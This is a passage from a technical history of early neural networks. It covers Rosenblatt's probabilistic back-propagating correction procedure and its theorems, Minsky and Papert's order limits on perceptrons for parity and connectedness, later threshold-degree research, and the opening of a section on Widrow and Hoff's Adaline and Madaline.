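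One could try every possible pattern of A-unit responses until one allows a solution, then teach the A-units that pattern. Rosenblatt rejected this because it "evades the real issue". The trainer would have to know the answer before training the network. The search would also be hopeless, since 20 A-units and 40 stimuli have up to 2^800 patterns, or about 10^241.

### The credit-assignment problem

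Two months before Rosenblatt's report, Minsky (1961) named the general problem "credit assignment" in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. A chess game involves many decisions but ends in a single win, loss or draw, and a learning program has to work out which decisions deserve the credit. Minsky quoted the computer scientist Allen Newell, who doubted that the result of a whole game carried enough information for a program to learn anything in the time available.

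Giving every decision an equal share of the credit can work if the decisions are largely independent. Minsky expected it to work much less well when decisions depend on one another in a hierarchy. He wrote that if each correction was also small enough to be safe, "the running times would become fantastic". He cited a program by Friedberg that tried to write short computer programs by rewarding individual instructions in the programs that succeeded. It solved a few extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance. Minsky thought the credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions, so he did not expect rewarding them one at a time to work well.

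Minsky complained that many people working on random networks "do not feel the urgency of this problem". That was fair to most perceptron research, which left the inner connections alone, but Rosenblatt's chapter is about exactly this problem. (His preface recommends Minsky's article as an entertaining account of the views of "the loyal opposition".)

Rosenblatt had already met a small version of this problem at the output. If a perceptron has two R-units and the trainer knows only that their combined response is wrong, correcting both units can fail. For example, suppose two stimuli each activate their own A-unit, and the required responses are (+1, −1) for the first and (−1, +1) for the second. If all the values start at +1, the first stimulus produces (+1, +1). Correcting both R-units eventually produces (−1, −1), which is also wrong, and further corrections lead back to (+1, +1). The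 network alternates between the two forever. With a separate error for each R-unit, ordinary error correction solves the problem.

### No slope to follow

With threshold units, changing a connection slightly to see whether the response improves usually reveals nothing. For example, an A-unit with a threshold of 50 might receive 40 from four lit points. If all four connections rise by 1, the unit receives 44, stays off and still sends 0 to the R-unit. A second increase brings its input to 48, which also has no effect. A third brings it to 52, which turns the unit on and changes the R-unit's sum by the full value of the A-unit's outgoing connection.

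Minsky used the term "mesa" phenomenon for a landscape in which small changes usually make either no difference or a large one, and it partly explained Friedberg's poor results. Threshold units show the same pattern, since the derivative of their output is infinite at the threshold and zero everywhere else. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) gave this as the reason its method, which follows the slope of the error, does not work with threshold units.

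R-units also have thresholds, so a small change in their weights often leaves the response unchanged. This does little harm because the trainer knows which response the R-unit should give and can keep adjusting its weighted sum in the right direction even while the response stays the same. For an A-unit, the trainer doesn't know which state is correct and has no slope to show which direction is better.

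### Theorem 1

Rosenblatt wanted a method that would assign an error to each A-unit without drawing on any knowledge of the solution. He therefore adopted a local information rule. The error assigned to an A-unit at a given moment may depend only on:

- the unit's own activity and the signals it receives
- the values of its outgoing connections
- the errors assigned to the units at the other ends of those connections

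Rosenblatt called a training procedure deterministic if the same network state always leads to the same correction, and if two parts of the network in identical states always receive identical corrections. His Theorem 1 states that even when a solution exists, it may be impossible to reach with any deterministic procedure that obeys the local information rule.

Rosenblatt proved this with a network of two S-units, two A-units with thresholds of 1, and two R-units. Variable connections link each S-unit to both A-units and each A-unit to both R-units. The first stimulus activates only S-unit 1 and requires the response (+1, −1). The second activates only S-unit 2 and requires (−1, +1).

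A solution is easy to find by hand. If the connections from S-unit 1 to A1 and from S-unit 2 to A2 are +1, and the two crossed connections are 0, each stimulus activates its own A-unit. The connections from A1 to R1 and from A2 to R2 can then be +1, and the crossed ones −1.

Now suppose instead that every connection starts at +1, and the trainer presents the first stimulus:

1. Both A-units receive 1 and switch on.
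2. Both R-units receive 2 and respond +1. This is right for R1 and wrong for R2.
3. Both A-units are active, so the correction to R2 lowers its connections from A1 and A2 by the same amount.
4. The two A-units have the same activity, the same input, the same outgoing values and the same errors at the other ends. Any error assigned to A1 must also go to A2, so their connections from S-unit 1 change by the same amount.

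A1 and A2 are still identical after the correction, and by the same reasoning they stay identical after every later stimulus. Together they can do no more than a single A-unit. If *v* is the value of either connection to R1, then R1 receives 2*v* when they are on and 0 when they are off. R1 can respond correctly to both stimuli only if 2*v* is positive for the first and negative for the second. These requirements contradict each other, so the argument also holds with only one output.

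### How much depends on the equal start?

The proof requires only that A1 and A2 have matching connections: each S-unit must connect equally to both, and both must connect equally to each R-unit. Changing a single value can remove the problem. If the connection from S-unit 1 to A2 starts at 0, the first stimulus activates only A1 and the second activates both A-units. This is the same overlap as in the earlier worked example of error correction, and the last layer can find a solution without any change to the S-to-A connections.

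A small difference in the starting values may not help, because of the thresholds. Suppose the connections from S-unit 1 to A1 and A2 start at 1.6 and 1.8, and each correction lowers both by 0.5. After one correction they are 1.1 and 1.3, and after two they are 0.6 and 0.8, so the two A-units switch off together. If they start at 1.3 and 1.6, a single correction takes them to 0.8 and 1.1, and only A2 stays on. With random starting values, the chance that the threshold falls between the two at some point is roughly the difference between them divided by the size of a correction. (A rule could also take account of the exact size of each A-unit's input, which the local information rule permits.)

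In most of Rosenblatt's networks, each A-unit has connections from its own random selection of retinal points, so two A-units will hardly ever be alike, even if all the values start out equal. The theorem therefore does not establish that a typical perceptron needs non-deterministic corrections, although Rosenblatt headed this part of his chapter "Necessity of Non-deterministic Correction Procedures". It shows that the A-units must be made to differ, which random wiring or random starting values can do once, without randomness in every correction. However, he did not prove that any deterministic rule would succeed once the A-units differed.

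The restriction to local information also matters, because a trainer who could number the A-units and always correct the lowest-numbered one first would separate the twins without using chance.

Later experiments on networks of smooth units also suggest that a very small difference can be enough. Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2019), in *Is Feature Diversity Necessary in Neural Network Initialization?*, found that training suffered when a network's features all started out identical, but that a relatively small amount of noise made up for it. Even the slight inconsistencies in ordinary calculations on graphics processors were enough. In *Beyond Signal Propagation* (2020), a later version of this work, they started a deep network with identical features and almost all its weights at 0, and trained it to high accuracy on standard benchmarks. Noise this small would help threshold units much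 less, because a difference in the seventh decimal place will almost never affect a correction if the rule responds only to whether a unit is on or off.

### The back-propagating procedure

Rosenblatt made the corrections themselves probabilistic. He called his method the back-propagating error correction procedure because it starts from the errors of the R-units and passes corrections back towards the retina. Unlike modern backpropagation, it uses no derivatives.

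When an R-unit is wrong, the procedure checks whether each A-unit is on and whether its connection to that R-unit has the same sign as the error. A connection with the same sign would push the R-unit towards the right response.

| A-unit | Effect of its connection on the R-unit | Error assigned to the A-unit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Pushes the wrong way | −1 (turn off) | *p₁* |
| On | Pushes the right way | None | – |
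| Off | Would push the right way | +1 (turn on) | *p₂* |
| Off | Would push the wrong way, or has the value 0 | +1 (turn on) | *p₃* |

If several R-units are wrong, the procedure adds up the errors each A-unit receives from them and uses only the sign of the total. A positive total raises the values of all the A-unit's active incoming connections by a fixed amount, and a negative total lowers them. Values can fall below zero, so training can make an A-unit stop responding to a stimulus, which the four-layer perceptron's rule cannot do.

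*p₁* is the probability of switching off a unit that contributes to the error, and *p₂* is the probability of switching on a unit that would help correct it. *p₃* is the probability of switching on a unit that would make the present error worse. Rosenblatt gave two reasons for including *p₃*. At the start of training, a stimulus may activate no A-units while every A-to-R value is zero or has the wrong sign, and *p₃* guarantees that some units will come on. It also prevents the network from permanently losing an A-unit it needs just because the unit's outgoing value has the wrong sign at some stage. *p₃* should usually be much smaller than the other two.

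In the network of Theorem 1, this procedure soon separates the twins. With every value at +1, the first stimulus makes R2 respond wrongly, and both A-units contribute to that response. If *p₁* is 0.9, the chance that exactly one of them receives an error is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. That A-unit's connection from S-unit 1 then falls to 0, so the unit stops responding to the first stimulus but still responds to the second. If both A-units receive an error, both switch off, and *p₂* and *p₃* provide another chance to separate them the next time the stimulus appears.

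The procedure is fairly crude because it ignores the size of the error and treats each A-unit separately. Suppose 100 active A-units have outgoing values of equal size, and 60 of them push the R-unit the wrong way. Switching off 21 of the 60 would be enough to correct the response. With *p₁* = 0.9, the procedure assigns an error to about 54 of them, and some of these may be needed for other stimuli.

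### A solution with probability 1

Rosenblatt's Theorem 2 applies to three-layer perceptrons with variable S-to-A connections and limits on the A-to-R values. It states that if a classification has a solution, the back-propagating procedure will find one in finite time with probability 1. The theorem requires every stimulus to keep recurring and *p₁*, *p₂* and *p₃* to lie strictly between 0 and 1.

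The proof follows the pattern of which A-units respond to which stimuli:

1. Suppose the present pattern allows a solution. If the S-to-A connections stay as they are for long enough, ordinary error correction in the last layer will find the solution. Since all three probabilities are less than 1, there is some chance that no A-unit receives an error during that time.
2. Suppose the present pattern does not allow a solution. Then some A-units are off when they should be on, or are on when they should be off and are pushing an R-unit the wrong way. Since all three probabilities are greater than 0, each of these A-units has some chance of receiving the error it needs. Rosenblatt argued that repeated corrections would eventually put them all right, as they would for an R-unit, and produce a pattern that allows a solution.
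3. If the pattern changes before the last layer has found a solution, the network will eventually reach another suitable pattern and get another attempt. If every attempt has at least some fixed chance of success, one of them will succeed with probability 1.

The limits on the A-to-R values are there to guarantee this fixed chance. The number of corrections the last layer needs depends partly on the size of its values at the start of an attempt. If these could grow without limit, later attempts might need ever longer periods without changes to the inner connections, and their chances of success might shrink towards zero. Even an endless series of attempts can then fail. For example, if the chances of success are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, there is about a 29% chance that all the attempts fail. Rosenblatt expected the theorem to hold without the limits, but he wrote that the necessary assumption,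 "though plausible, still remains to be rigorously proven".

Step 2 seems to have a similar problem, since the theorem does not limit the S-to-A values. An A-unit whose incoming values have drifted far needs a long run of corrections in the right direction, and its chance of getting one could also shrink.

Theorem 2 gives no useful limit on the training time. Suppose the last layer needs 100 corrections, and at each of them one active A-unit is pushing the output in the wrong direction. With *p₁* = 0.9, the chance that the inner connections never change as a result is 0.1^100. A real network could do far better, because many corrections to an A-unit do not carry it across its threshold and so do not change its responses, but the proof does not account for this.

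The theorem's guarantee would also hold for much worse procedures. Rosenblatt noted that random changes to every connection would eventually find a solution too, if all the values had limits. Minsky and Papert's objection to promises of eventual success therefore has more force here than against the convergence theorem, which comes with a bound. In 1985, before presenting their own rule, Rumelhart and colleagues still wrote that networks with hidden units had "no equally powerful rule" to the one for perceptrons. Theorem 2 is formally the same kind of guarantee, but their description seems fair if a powerful rule has to be reasonably fast.

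Rosenblatt knew from experiment that random corrections could make learning much slower. Under ordinary error correction, ten perceptrons with fixed inner connections all learned to tell horizontal from vertical bars perfectly within 300 stimuli. When the direction of each correction was random, only two of the ten had learned to do so after 2,000 stimuli. The back-propagating procedure wastes less time because only the choice of A-units to correct is random, and the corrections usually go in a helpful direction.

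### Kesler's simulations

Carl Kesler, one of the project's programmers, tested the procedure on the same task. The stimuli were 20 horizontal and 20 vertical bars, each 4 points wide and 20 long, shown in random order on a 20-by-20 retina with its opposite edges joined. Every S-to-A connection started at +10. The settings below are from Rosenblatt, except for the activity row, which is calculated from them.

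| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons averaged | 20 | 10 |
| A-units in each | 50 | 20 |
| Connections to each A-unit | 10 | 4 or 50 |
| Threshold of each A-unit | 50 | 8 or 100 |
| A-units that a bar activates at the start, on average | 1.6 | 12 or 11 |
| Values of (*p₁*, *p₂*, *p₃*) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5, 0.1), (0.9, 0.3, 0.1), (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.3, 0.1), (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) |
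| Sum of exactly zero at the R-unit | Counted as half right | Counted as an error |

Both experiments also included perceptrons with fixed inner connections for comparison.

Letting the inner connections change helped most clearly in the second experiment, which used 20 A-units and 40 bars. That is two stimuli for every A-to-R value, which is Cover's capacity for random classifications. Rosenblatt expected many of these networks to have no solution for the bars unless their inner connections could change. Perceptrons with 50 connections to each A-unit did worse than those with four when the inner connections were fixed, but overtook them when these connections could change, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1.

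Letting the connections to each A-unit change had little effect when there were only four of them. Rosenblatt attributed this to the small number of possible arrangements. An A-unit with many connections, he argued, can "take its pick" of useful arrangements, since training can reduce the connections it doesn't need to zero. The network with many connections per A-unit had 1,000 adjustable inner connections in total, while the network with four per A-unit had 80.

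Variable connections could also make learning worse. Rosenblatt reported that the network became unstable if the probabilities were large and the thresholds of the A-units were small enough. The inner connections would change while the last layer was still moving towards a solution that their old arrangement allowed. Low thresholds probably add to the problem because fewer corrections can then switch an A-unit on or off.

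The networks performed better when their inner connections changed slowly. To make the networks more stable, Kesler's program also corrected the last layer first and changed the inner connections only if the response was still wrong. This concentrated the inner changes on stimuli whose responses the last layer could not quickly correct, especially stimuli that activated no A-units.

Stimuli that activated no A-units must have been common in the first experiment. Each A-unit needed five of its ten points to be lit, but a bar covers only a fifth of the retina, so about one bar in five would have activated no A-units at the start. A network with fixed inner connections can never learn those bars, so it could score at most about 90% on average, even if a sum of zero earned half marks. The back-propagating procedure can fix this by bringing inactive A-units into use, but lower thresholds could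 too. At least part of any advantage over the fixed networks in this experiment may therefore come from a poor choice of threshold.

Rosenblatt concluded that adjusting the inner connections could improve performance considerably, and that *p₁* should generally be the largest of the three probabilities and *p₃* the smallest. Only one combination in the table has that order, so he had little evidence for recommending it.

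Rosenblatt acknowledged that he had used small perceptrons to show the procedure "to its best advantage", because they would perform poorly with fixed inner connections. The experiments therefore suggest that the procedure can improve a network with too few A-units or badly arranged ones, but they do not establish whether it is a better use of effort than adding more A-units. His other experiments on the bars mostly used 300 A-units with fixed inner connections, and those networks learned the task well. He had no theory to predict how the procedure would perform on larger networks or harder tasks.

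Rosenblatt suggested that the procedure could have a benefit that adding A-units would not. A trainer could first teach the perceptron several tasks with one kind of stimulus, such as line drawings or blobs, and then teach it a new task with the same kind. He expected it to learn the new task faster than a network that still had its original random connections, because its A-units would have adapted to that kind of stimulus. He did not report any test of this idea.

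## Minsky and Papert's measure of difficulty

Rosenblatt had no way to tell from a description of a task, such as deciding whether a figure is in one piece, what kind of A-units the task needs. Minsky and Papert took up this problem in *Perceptrons*. Their main theorems show that a perceptron cannot do some tasks, however many features it has and however well its weights are chosen, unless some of the features depend on a large part of the retina. The theorems do not involve learning or random wiring.

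### A vote of partial predicates

In the book, a figure *X* is a set of black points on the retina. The perceptron judges it in two stages. It first computes a set of yes-or-no features, which the book calls partial predicates and writes as φ, each independently of the others. It then accepts the figure if their weighted sum exceeds a threshold:

*α₁φ₁(X) + α₂φ₂(X) + α₃φ₃(X) + … > θ*

The features correspond to Rosenblatt's A-units, which were threshold units, but a feature can be any function of the points it depends on. This makes the impossibility results stronger, because they also apply to networks with more sophisticated A-units than his.

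Since a feature could otherwise be the whole predicate, the division into stages means something only if the features are easy to compute. Minsky and Papert admitted that they had no general definition of "easy". They used two substitutes:

- In an **order-limited** perceptron, each feature depends on at most *k* points, which can be anywhere on the retina.
- In a **diameter-limited** perceptron, each feature depends only on points inside a region of some fixed diameter, much smaller than the retina.

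The order of a predicate is the smallest *k* for which a perceptron can compute it using features that each depend on at most *k* points. XOR has order 2. Multiplying out turns any feature that depends on *k* points into a weighted sum of masks of at most *k* points, so the proofs about order need only cover masks.

### Convexity and other easy cases

A figure is not convex if a point between two of its points lies outside it. To test for this, Minsky and Papert assigned a feature to each pair of points. The feature is on if both points are black and their midpoint is white. The figure is convex if no feature is on, so the perceptron accepts it when the sum of the features is less than 1. Each feature depends on three points, so convexity has an order of at most 3 on a retina of any size.

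This test rejects a figure if any single feature rejects it, so it cannot test for connectedness. Suppose two long black bars are separated by a gap one square wide and more than *k* squares long. Some feature must reject this figure, because it is in two pieces. But that feature depends on at most *k* points, so at least one square in the gap does not affect it. Blackening that square joins the bars, and the feature still wrongly rejects the figure. In a weighted vote, other features can outweigh that one, so ruling out the general case takes more work.

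Minsky and Papert worked out the orders of many other properties:

| Property of the figure | Order |
|---|---|
| More than *M* black points | 1 |
| Exactly *M* black points | 2 |
| Symmetric about a given line | 2 |
| Solid and convex | at most 3 |
| The outline of a square | 3 |
| The outline of a circle | at most 4 |
| In one piece | grows with the retina |
| An odd number of black points | the number of points on the retina |

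The second row follows from simple algebra. If *m* points are black, then *m* = *M* exactly when (*m* − *M*)² is less than 1. Since *m*² equals *m* plus twice the number of black pairs, this test can be computed from single points and pairs.

The order of a property is often counterintuitive. Three points are enough for the outline of a square, although checking that the sides are equal might seem to need four. Combining two easy properties can also produce a very hard one. Let A, B and C be separate regions of the retina of equal size. "More black points in A than in C" and "more black points in B than in C" each have order 1, but the order of "both of these are true" grows without limit as the regions grow. Minsky and Papert called this the and/or theorem.

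### Four figures that defeat local features

The proof of the theorem on diameter-limited perceptrons and connectedness uses only four figures. Each has three long horizontal lines, one above another. At each end, a short vertical stroke joins the middle line to either the top or the bottom line.

| Figure | Left stroke joins | Right stroke joins | In one piece? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | top and middle | top and middle | No, the bottom line is separate |
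| 2 | middle and bottom | top and middle | Yes |
| 3 | top and middle | middle and bottom | Yes |
| 4 | middle and bottom | middle and bottom | No, the top line is separate |

Suppose the lines are so long that no feature depends on points near both ends, and that a perceptron classifies the first three figures correctly.

1. The sum for figure 1 is not above the threshold.
2. Moving the left stroke produces figure 2, whose sum is above the threshold. The move has therefore added some positive amount *a*, and all of it came from features near the left end.
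3. Moving the right stroke instead produces figure 3, so this move adds a positive amount *b*, all from features near the right end.
4. Moving both strokes produces figure 4. Each group of features changes exactly as before, so the sum rises by *a* + *b*. It is now higher than for either of the connected figures, and the perceptron wrongly accepts figure 4.

This is the contradiction that rules out XOR for a single threshold unit, with the two strokes in place of the two inputs. By the same argument, a diameter-limited perceptron cannot recognise figures with exactly one black point. Adding a point to a blank retina has to raise the sum above the threshold, and a second point far away then raises it further.

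A task can have a low order and still need features that are not local. "Exactly one black point" has order 2, but the pairs have to include points at every distance. Conversely, local features are enough for some tasks that sound geometrically difficult. Minsky and Papert described a diameter-limited perceptron that recognises triangles. Features that detect corners have a weight of 1, and features that detect any pattern other than a corner, a piece of line, solid black or blank have a very large weight. The perceptron accepts a figure if the sum is less than 4. Minsky and Papert presented this as a trick that would not extend far. The perceptron also accepts a blank retina, and although a similar machine can recognise rectangles by their right angles, it cannot pick out the squares.

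### Parity has the highest possible order

Parity is true when the number of black points is odd. On a retina of *n* points its order is *n*, so at least one feature has to depend on every point. Minsky and Papert proved this by averaging over all the ways to rearrange the retina:

1. Suppose that a weighted vote of masks, each covering at most *k* points, computes parity. There are finitely many figures, so the threshold can be set where no sum equals it.
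2. Rearranging the points does not change how many are black. If each mask's weight moves to the mask that covers the rearranged points, the new vote therefore also computes parity.
3. Take the average of the votes for all *n*! rearrangements. Every one of them is above the threshold for odd figures and below it for even ones, so the average is too. In the average vote, all masks of the same size have the same weight.
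4. If *m* points are black, the number of active masks of size *j* is C(*m*, *j*), which is a polynomial of degree *j* in *m*. The average sum is therefore a polynomial in *m* of degree at most *k*.
5. This polynomial is below the threshold at *m* = 0, above it at 1, below it at 2, and so on up to *n*. It crosses the threshold *n* times. A polynomial of degree *k* can cross a given level at most *k* times, so *k* is at least *n*.

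Since no mask can cover more than *n* points, the order is exactly *n*. For three points, the following sum works:

*x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + 4x₁x₂x₃*

With zero, one, two and three black points, the weighted sum equals 0, 1, 2 − 2 = 0 and 3 − 6 + 4 = 1. A weighted sum that uses only single points and pairs would average to a quadratic in the number of black points, which cannot cross the threshold three times.

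One can also check the three-point case directly. Four figures are odd (the three single points and the full set) and four are even (the blank retina and the three pairs). Each point is black in two odd figures and two even ones, and each pair is black in one of each. A vote without the triple therefore has the same total over the odd figures as over the even ones, whatever the weights, but parity requires every odd figure to have a higher sum than every even one.

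The shortcut works for any *n*. If a feature does not depend on some point, adding or removing that point changes the parity of the figure but not the feature's output. The feature is therefore on for as many odd figures as even ones. This meets the condition of Rosenblatt's 1962 test, which rules out a solution if the ratio of positive to negative stimuli is the same for every A-unit. His book therefore already contained enough to prove the parity theorem for his own networks. The averaging method is longer, but it can also deal with connectedness.

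### Connectedness

To analyze connectedness, Minsky and Papert first divided some of the points into *m* boxes of 4*m*² points each and asked whether every box contains at least one black point. The order of this predicate is at least *m*.

The proof starts by averaging over rearrangements within each box, which turns the vote into a polynomial of degree at most *k* in the numbers of black points in the boxes. Let *t* be a whole number from 0 to 2*m*, and let the first box contain (*t* − 1)² black points, the second (*t* − 3)², the third (*t* − 5)², and so on. Exactly one box is empty when *t* is odd, and none is when *t* is even, so the polynomial crosses the threshold 2*m* times as *t* goes from 0 to 2*m*. This requires a degree of at least 2*m* in *t*. Since each number of black points is the square of a linear expression in *t*, the degree is at most 2*k*, so *k* must be at least *m*.

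This result extends to connectedness through a grid of 2*m* + 1 rows in which every odd-numbered row is completely black and the even-numbered rows are the boxes. The figure is connected exactly when each even-numbered row contains a black square. A perceptron that recognises connected figures could therefore solve the box puzzle, so connectedness also has an order of at least *m*. Larger retinas have room for more and larger boxes, so no fixed *k* is enough for retinas of every size.

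A small example shows why pairs of squares are not enough to tell whether a figure is connected. Four solid black rows are separated by three rows of four squares each. In one figure, these three rows contain 4, 1 and 1 black squares, so everything is connected. In another, they contain 3, 3 and 0, so the figure is in two pieces. Both figures have six black squares between the solid rows, which form six pairs in the same row and nine pairs in different rows. After averaging, a vote of order 2 depends only on these three counts, so it gives both figures the same sum.

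The box proof gives an order that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of points. For a flat grid, Minsky and Papert soon raised this lower bound to the square root of the number of points, which makes the order at least proportional to the grid's width. On a torus, where each edge of the grid meets the opposite edge, the order is proportional to the number of points. According to Minsky and Papert, a perceptron for connectedness on a 100-by-100 torus needs features that each depend on "many hundreds of points", which makes them hardly local.

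### Which topological properties have bounded order?

A topological property is one that stays the same when a figure bends or stretches without tearing or joining. Connectedness is an example, and so is the number of holes. The Euler number, which is the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes, is another, and a vote of small features can compute it. On a square grid it equals

(black squares) − (pairs of black squares that share a side) + (2-by-2 black blocks)

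For a ring of eight squares around a hole, this gives 8 − 8 + 0 = 0, which is one piece minus one hole. No term depends on more than four squares, so a predicate such as "the Euler number is at least 1" has order at most 4.

The book also contains a theorem by Michael Paterson showing that a topological property whose order stays bounded as the retina grows can depend only on the Euler number. Such a property can switch between true and false only a limited number of times as the Euler number rises. A solid blob has an Euler number of 1, and so do two blobs if one of them has a hole. No topological property of bounded order can therefore distinguish these two figures on large retinas, although only the first is in one piece.

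### The cost in weights and features

Every predicate on *n* points has an order of at most *n*, so a perceptron with large enough features can compute any of them. Minsky and Papert argued that earlier perceptron research had not realistically accounted for the resources this requires.

Parity is difficult partly because it requires large weights. In the formula for three-point parity, the triple has a weight of 4. The direct check shows that the total over the four odd figures exceeds the total over the four even ones by exactly the triple's weight, so that weight must be at least 4 if every odd figure is to score at least 1 more than every even one. With *n* points, the largest mask needs a weight of at least 2^(*n*−1) times the gap between odd and even sums. That factor is 524,288 for 20 points and about 10^120 for the 400 points of the Mark I, which stored its weights as the positions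 of potentiometers. Parity also needs every possible mask. Minsky and Papert calculated that storing all the weights with equal precision would take about twice as many bits as listing the even figures.

For some predicates, the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest grows faster than exponentially. Later work found that restricting the features can cause such large weights. *Lower Bound on Weights of Large Degree Threshold Functions* (Podolskii, 2012) constructs predicates that masks of limited size can represent only with whole-number weights whose number of digits grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If masks can cover all the inputs, the number of digits only has to grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

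Even low-order predicates can need many features. On a 20-by-20 grid, the convexity test needs 19,800, one for each pair of points with another grid point midway between them. The Mark I had 512 A-units. The convexity test's result also depends on whether any of its features is on, so a single faulty unit could make it wrong. For high-order predicates, there are so many possible features that a random selection of reasonable size is unlikely to include the right ones.

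Other methods can compute parity and connectedness with little memory. A program can find the parity by going through the points one at a time and storing only whether the count so far is odd or even. For connectedness, Minsky and Papert gave a step-by-step procedure that scans the grid row by row or column by column and, whenever it enters a black area, follows its edge. If it gets back to where it started without meeting any point that it scanned earlier, it has found a separate piece. The procedure stores only two positions at a time, which takes about 40 binary digits for a million-point grid. These tasks are hard for a perceptron because it has to compute all its features independently and combine them in one step, while the procedure can use each result to decide what to examine next.

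### Learning needs prior structure

Minsky and Papert concluded from these results that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure". They therefore expected little from adjusting the weights of features that nobody had chosen for the task.

Minsky and Papert anticipated the objection that people seem able to learn almost anything. They replied that the brain already has a great deal of structure and that culture supplies more. People also take years to become such versatile learners, which fits the idea that new learning depends on earlier learning.

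The theorems support this conclusion only in part. They prove that if the features are too small, no amount of training the weights will help. They do not show where better features must come from. A designer can supply them, as with the corner detectors for triangles, but earlier learning might also produce them, as Rosenblatt hoped. The reply about human development allows for something similar.

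### Which of Rosenblatt's machines do the theorems cover?

Rosenblatt's definition of a perceptron did not require A-units to be local or to have few connections. *Minsky & Papert's “Perceptrons”* (2017) quotes a review of the book in which Block objected that Minsky and Papert had used the word "perceptron" for "a restricted subset of the general class".

Still, many of the machines Rosenblatt's group studied fall within this subset. Minsky and Papert classed Rosenblatt's randomly wired perceptrons as order-limited, and Kesler's simulations fit that description. Kesler's A-units each had 4, 10 or 50 connections to a retina of 400 points. No number of such units could represent parity on the whole retina. Training the inner connections would not change this, because the back-propagating procedure adjusts existing connections but never connects an A-unit to new points.

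The theorems establish less about connectedness for machines of this size. The box proof for *m* = 3 needs rows of 36 squares. On a flat 20-by-20 grid it therefore shows only that the order is at least 2, and the example with four solid rows raises this bound to 3. The theorems are mainly about what happens as retinas grow. The diameter-limited theorem hardly applies to Rosenblatt's random networks, since most of them drew each A-unit's connections from all over the retina.

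The order theorems do not limit some other perceptrons at all. In Rosenblatt's universal construction, every A-unit depends on the whole retina, and there is one A-unit per stimulus. But large features do not always require exponentially many units. A network can have *n* A-units, each connected to every point with values of +1, with thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to *n*. If *m* points are black, the first *m* units switch on. If the first unit has an outgoing value of +1 and the others alternate between −2 and +2, starting with −2, the R-unit receives +1 when *m* is odd and −1 when *m* is even. A blank retina produces a sum of zero, but Rosenblatt did not normally count it as a stimulus. Minsky and Papert had themselves published a nearly identical solution in 1967.

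This is an elementary perceptron in Rosenblatt's sense. It would need 400 A-units with 400 connections each for the Mark I's retina, while a vote of masks would need about 10^120 masks. The exponential growth in the number of features needed for parity therefore comes from using masks, which Rosenblatt's definition of the perceptron does not require. However, someone has to choose the thresholds with counting in mind, as one would expect from the prior-structure thesis.

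The order theorems also do not apply to the four-layer perceptron. Each A″ unit can receive signals from every A′ unit, so it can depend on the whole retina even if each A′ unit has only a few connections.

Much of the significance of Minsky and Papert's results therefore depends on whether the number of inputs is a good measure of how simple a feature is. More inputs mean more work for someone wiring a machine by hand, but a threshold unit with 400 inputs is still a simple device that follows the same rule as one with four. Minsky and Papert suspected that at least some of their results "might not survive minor relaxations of the definitions". They had already found such a relaxation for parity, but not for connectedness.

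### From order to threshold degree

Theoretical computer scientists still study the order of predicates, usually calling it threshold degree or sign degree. A mask is a product of inputs, so a weighted sum of masks is a polynomial. The threshold degree of a yes-or-no function is the lowest degree of any polynomial whose sign gives the right answer for every input. Sherstov and Wu (2019), in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on the Threshold Degree and Sign-Rank of AC^0*, trace the formal study of this quantity to Minsky and Papert's book.

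The box puzzle is close to the hardest example of its kind. Two layers of logic gates can compute it, with an OR gate for each box and an AND gate that combines them. With *n* points in total, its threshold degree is at least about *n*^(1/3). Three decades later, Adam Klivans and Rocco Servedio proved that no two-layer circuit of this sort needs a much higher degree if its size is at most polynomial in *n*. Sherstov and Wu then constructed circuits with more layers. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their circuits with *k* layers have a degree of at least *n*^((*k*−1)/(*k*+1)), which is the square root of *n* for three layers and *n*^0.8 for nine. So a fairly small circuit with few layers can compute something for which a weighted vote needs very large features.

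Researchers also use the measure to design learning algorithms. If a function has a low degree *d*, a program can list all the masks of up to *d* inputs and find suitable weights by linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. This takes time polynomial in the number of masks. By 2019 the fastest known algorithm for learning two-layer formulas worked this way.

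For about forty years, averaging over rearrangements was essentially the only way to prove that a function has a high degree, according to *The intersection of two halfspaces has high threshold degree* (2009). The method works only for functions with a lot of symmetry, or functions derived from such functions. The paper's title refers to the same kind of problem as the and/or theorem, in which two conditions of order 1 must both hold.

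Anthony (2026), in *Almost every Boolean function has central threshold degree*, proved a 1991 conjecture that almost every yes-or-no function of *n* inputs has a threshold degree of *n*/2 if *n* is even, or one of the two whole numbers nearest to *n*/2 if *n* is odd. This agrees with Cover's capacity of two patterns per weight. There are as many masks as figures, and about half of the masks cover at most half the inputs, so a perceptron limited to those masks has about one weight for every two figures. On a retina of 400 points, nearly every predicate therefore needs features that depend on 200 of them, while parity needs all 400 and convexity at most three.

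## How hidden layers came to be trained by gradients

Minsky and Papert's theorems show how large the features for a task must be, but not how a network could learn them. Besides Rosenblatt's group, two groups in California built networks of threshold units in the early 1960s. Both trained the units that receive the input, but they could do this only by holding constant the way the output combined those units.

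### Adaline and Madaline

Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff at Stanford University introduced Adaline, short for "adaptive linear element", in 1960. It is a single threshold unit, much like Rosenblatt's R-unit, but with a different training rule. The perceptron rule depends only on whether the response is right. The Widrow-Hoff rule depends on the weighted sum *s* before the threshold turns it into +1 or −1. If *t* is the required response, each weight changes by

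η(*t* − *s*)*x*

where *x* is the input on that connection and η is a small number called the learning rate. If *t* is +1 and *s* is 0.2, the response is already right, but the rule still raises the sum towards 1. These changes follow the steepest way down on the squared error (*t* − *s*)², a method called gradient descent. A gradient rule for single units therefore existed in 1960, but it needs a required response for the unit, and nobody supplies one for a hidden unit.

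A Madaline ("many Adalines") feeds the same input to several Adalines and combines their outputs in a fixed unit that computes AND, OR or a majority vote. Its first stage is adjustable and its second is fixed, the reverse of Rosenblatt's elementary perceptron. A Madaline with two Adalines and an AND unit can compute XOR if one Adaline responds when at least one input is on and the other responds unless both are on.

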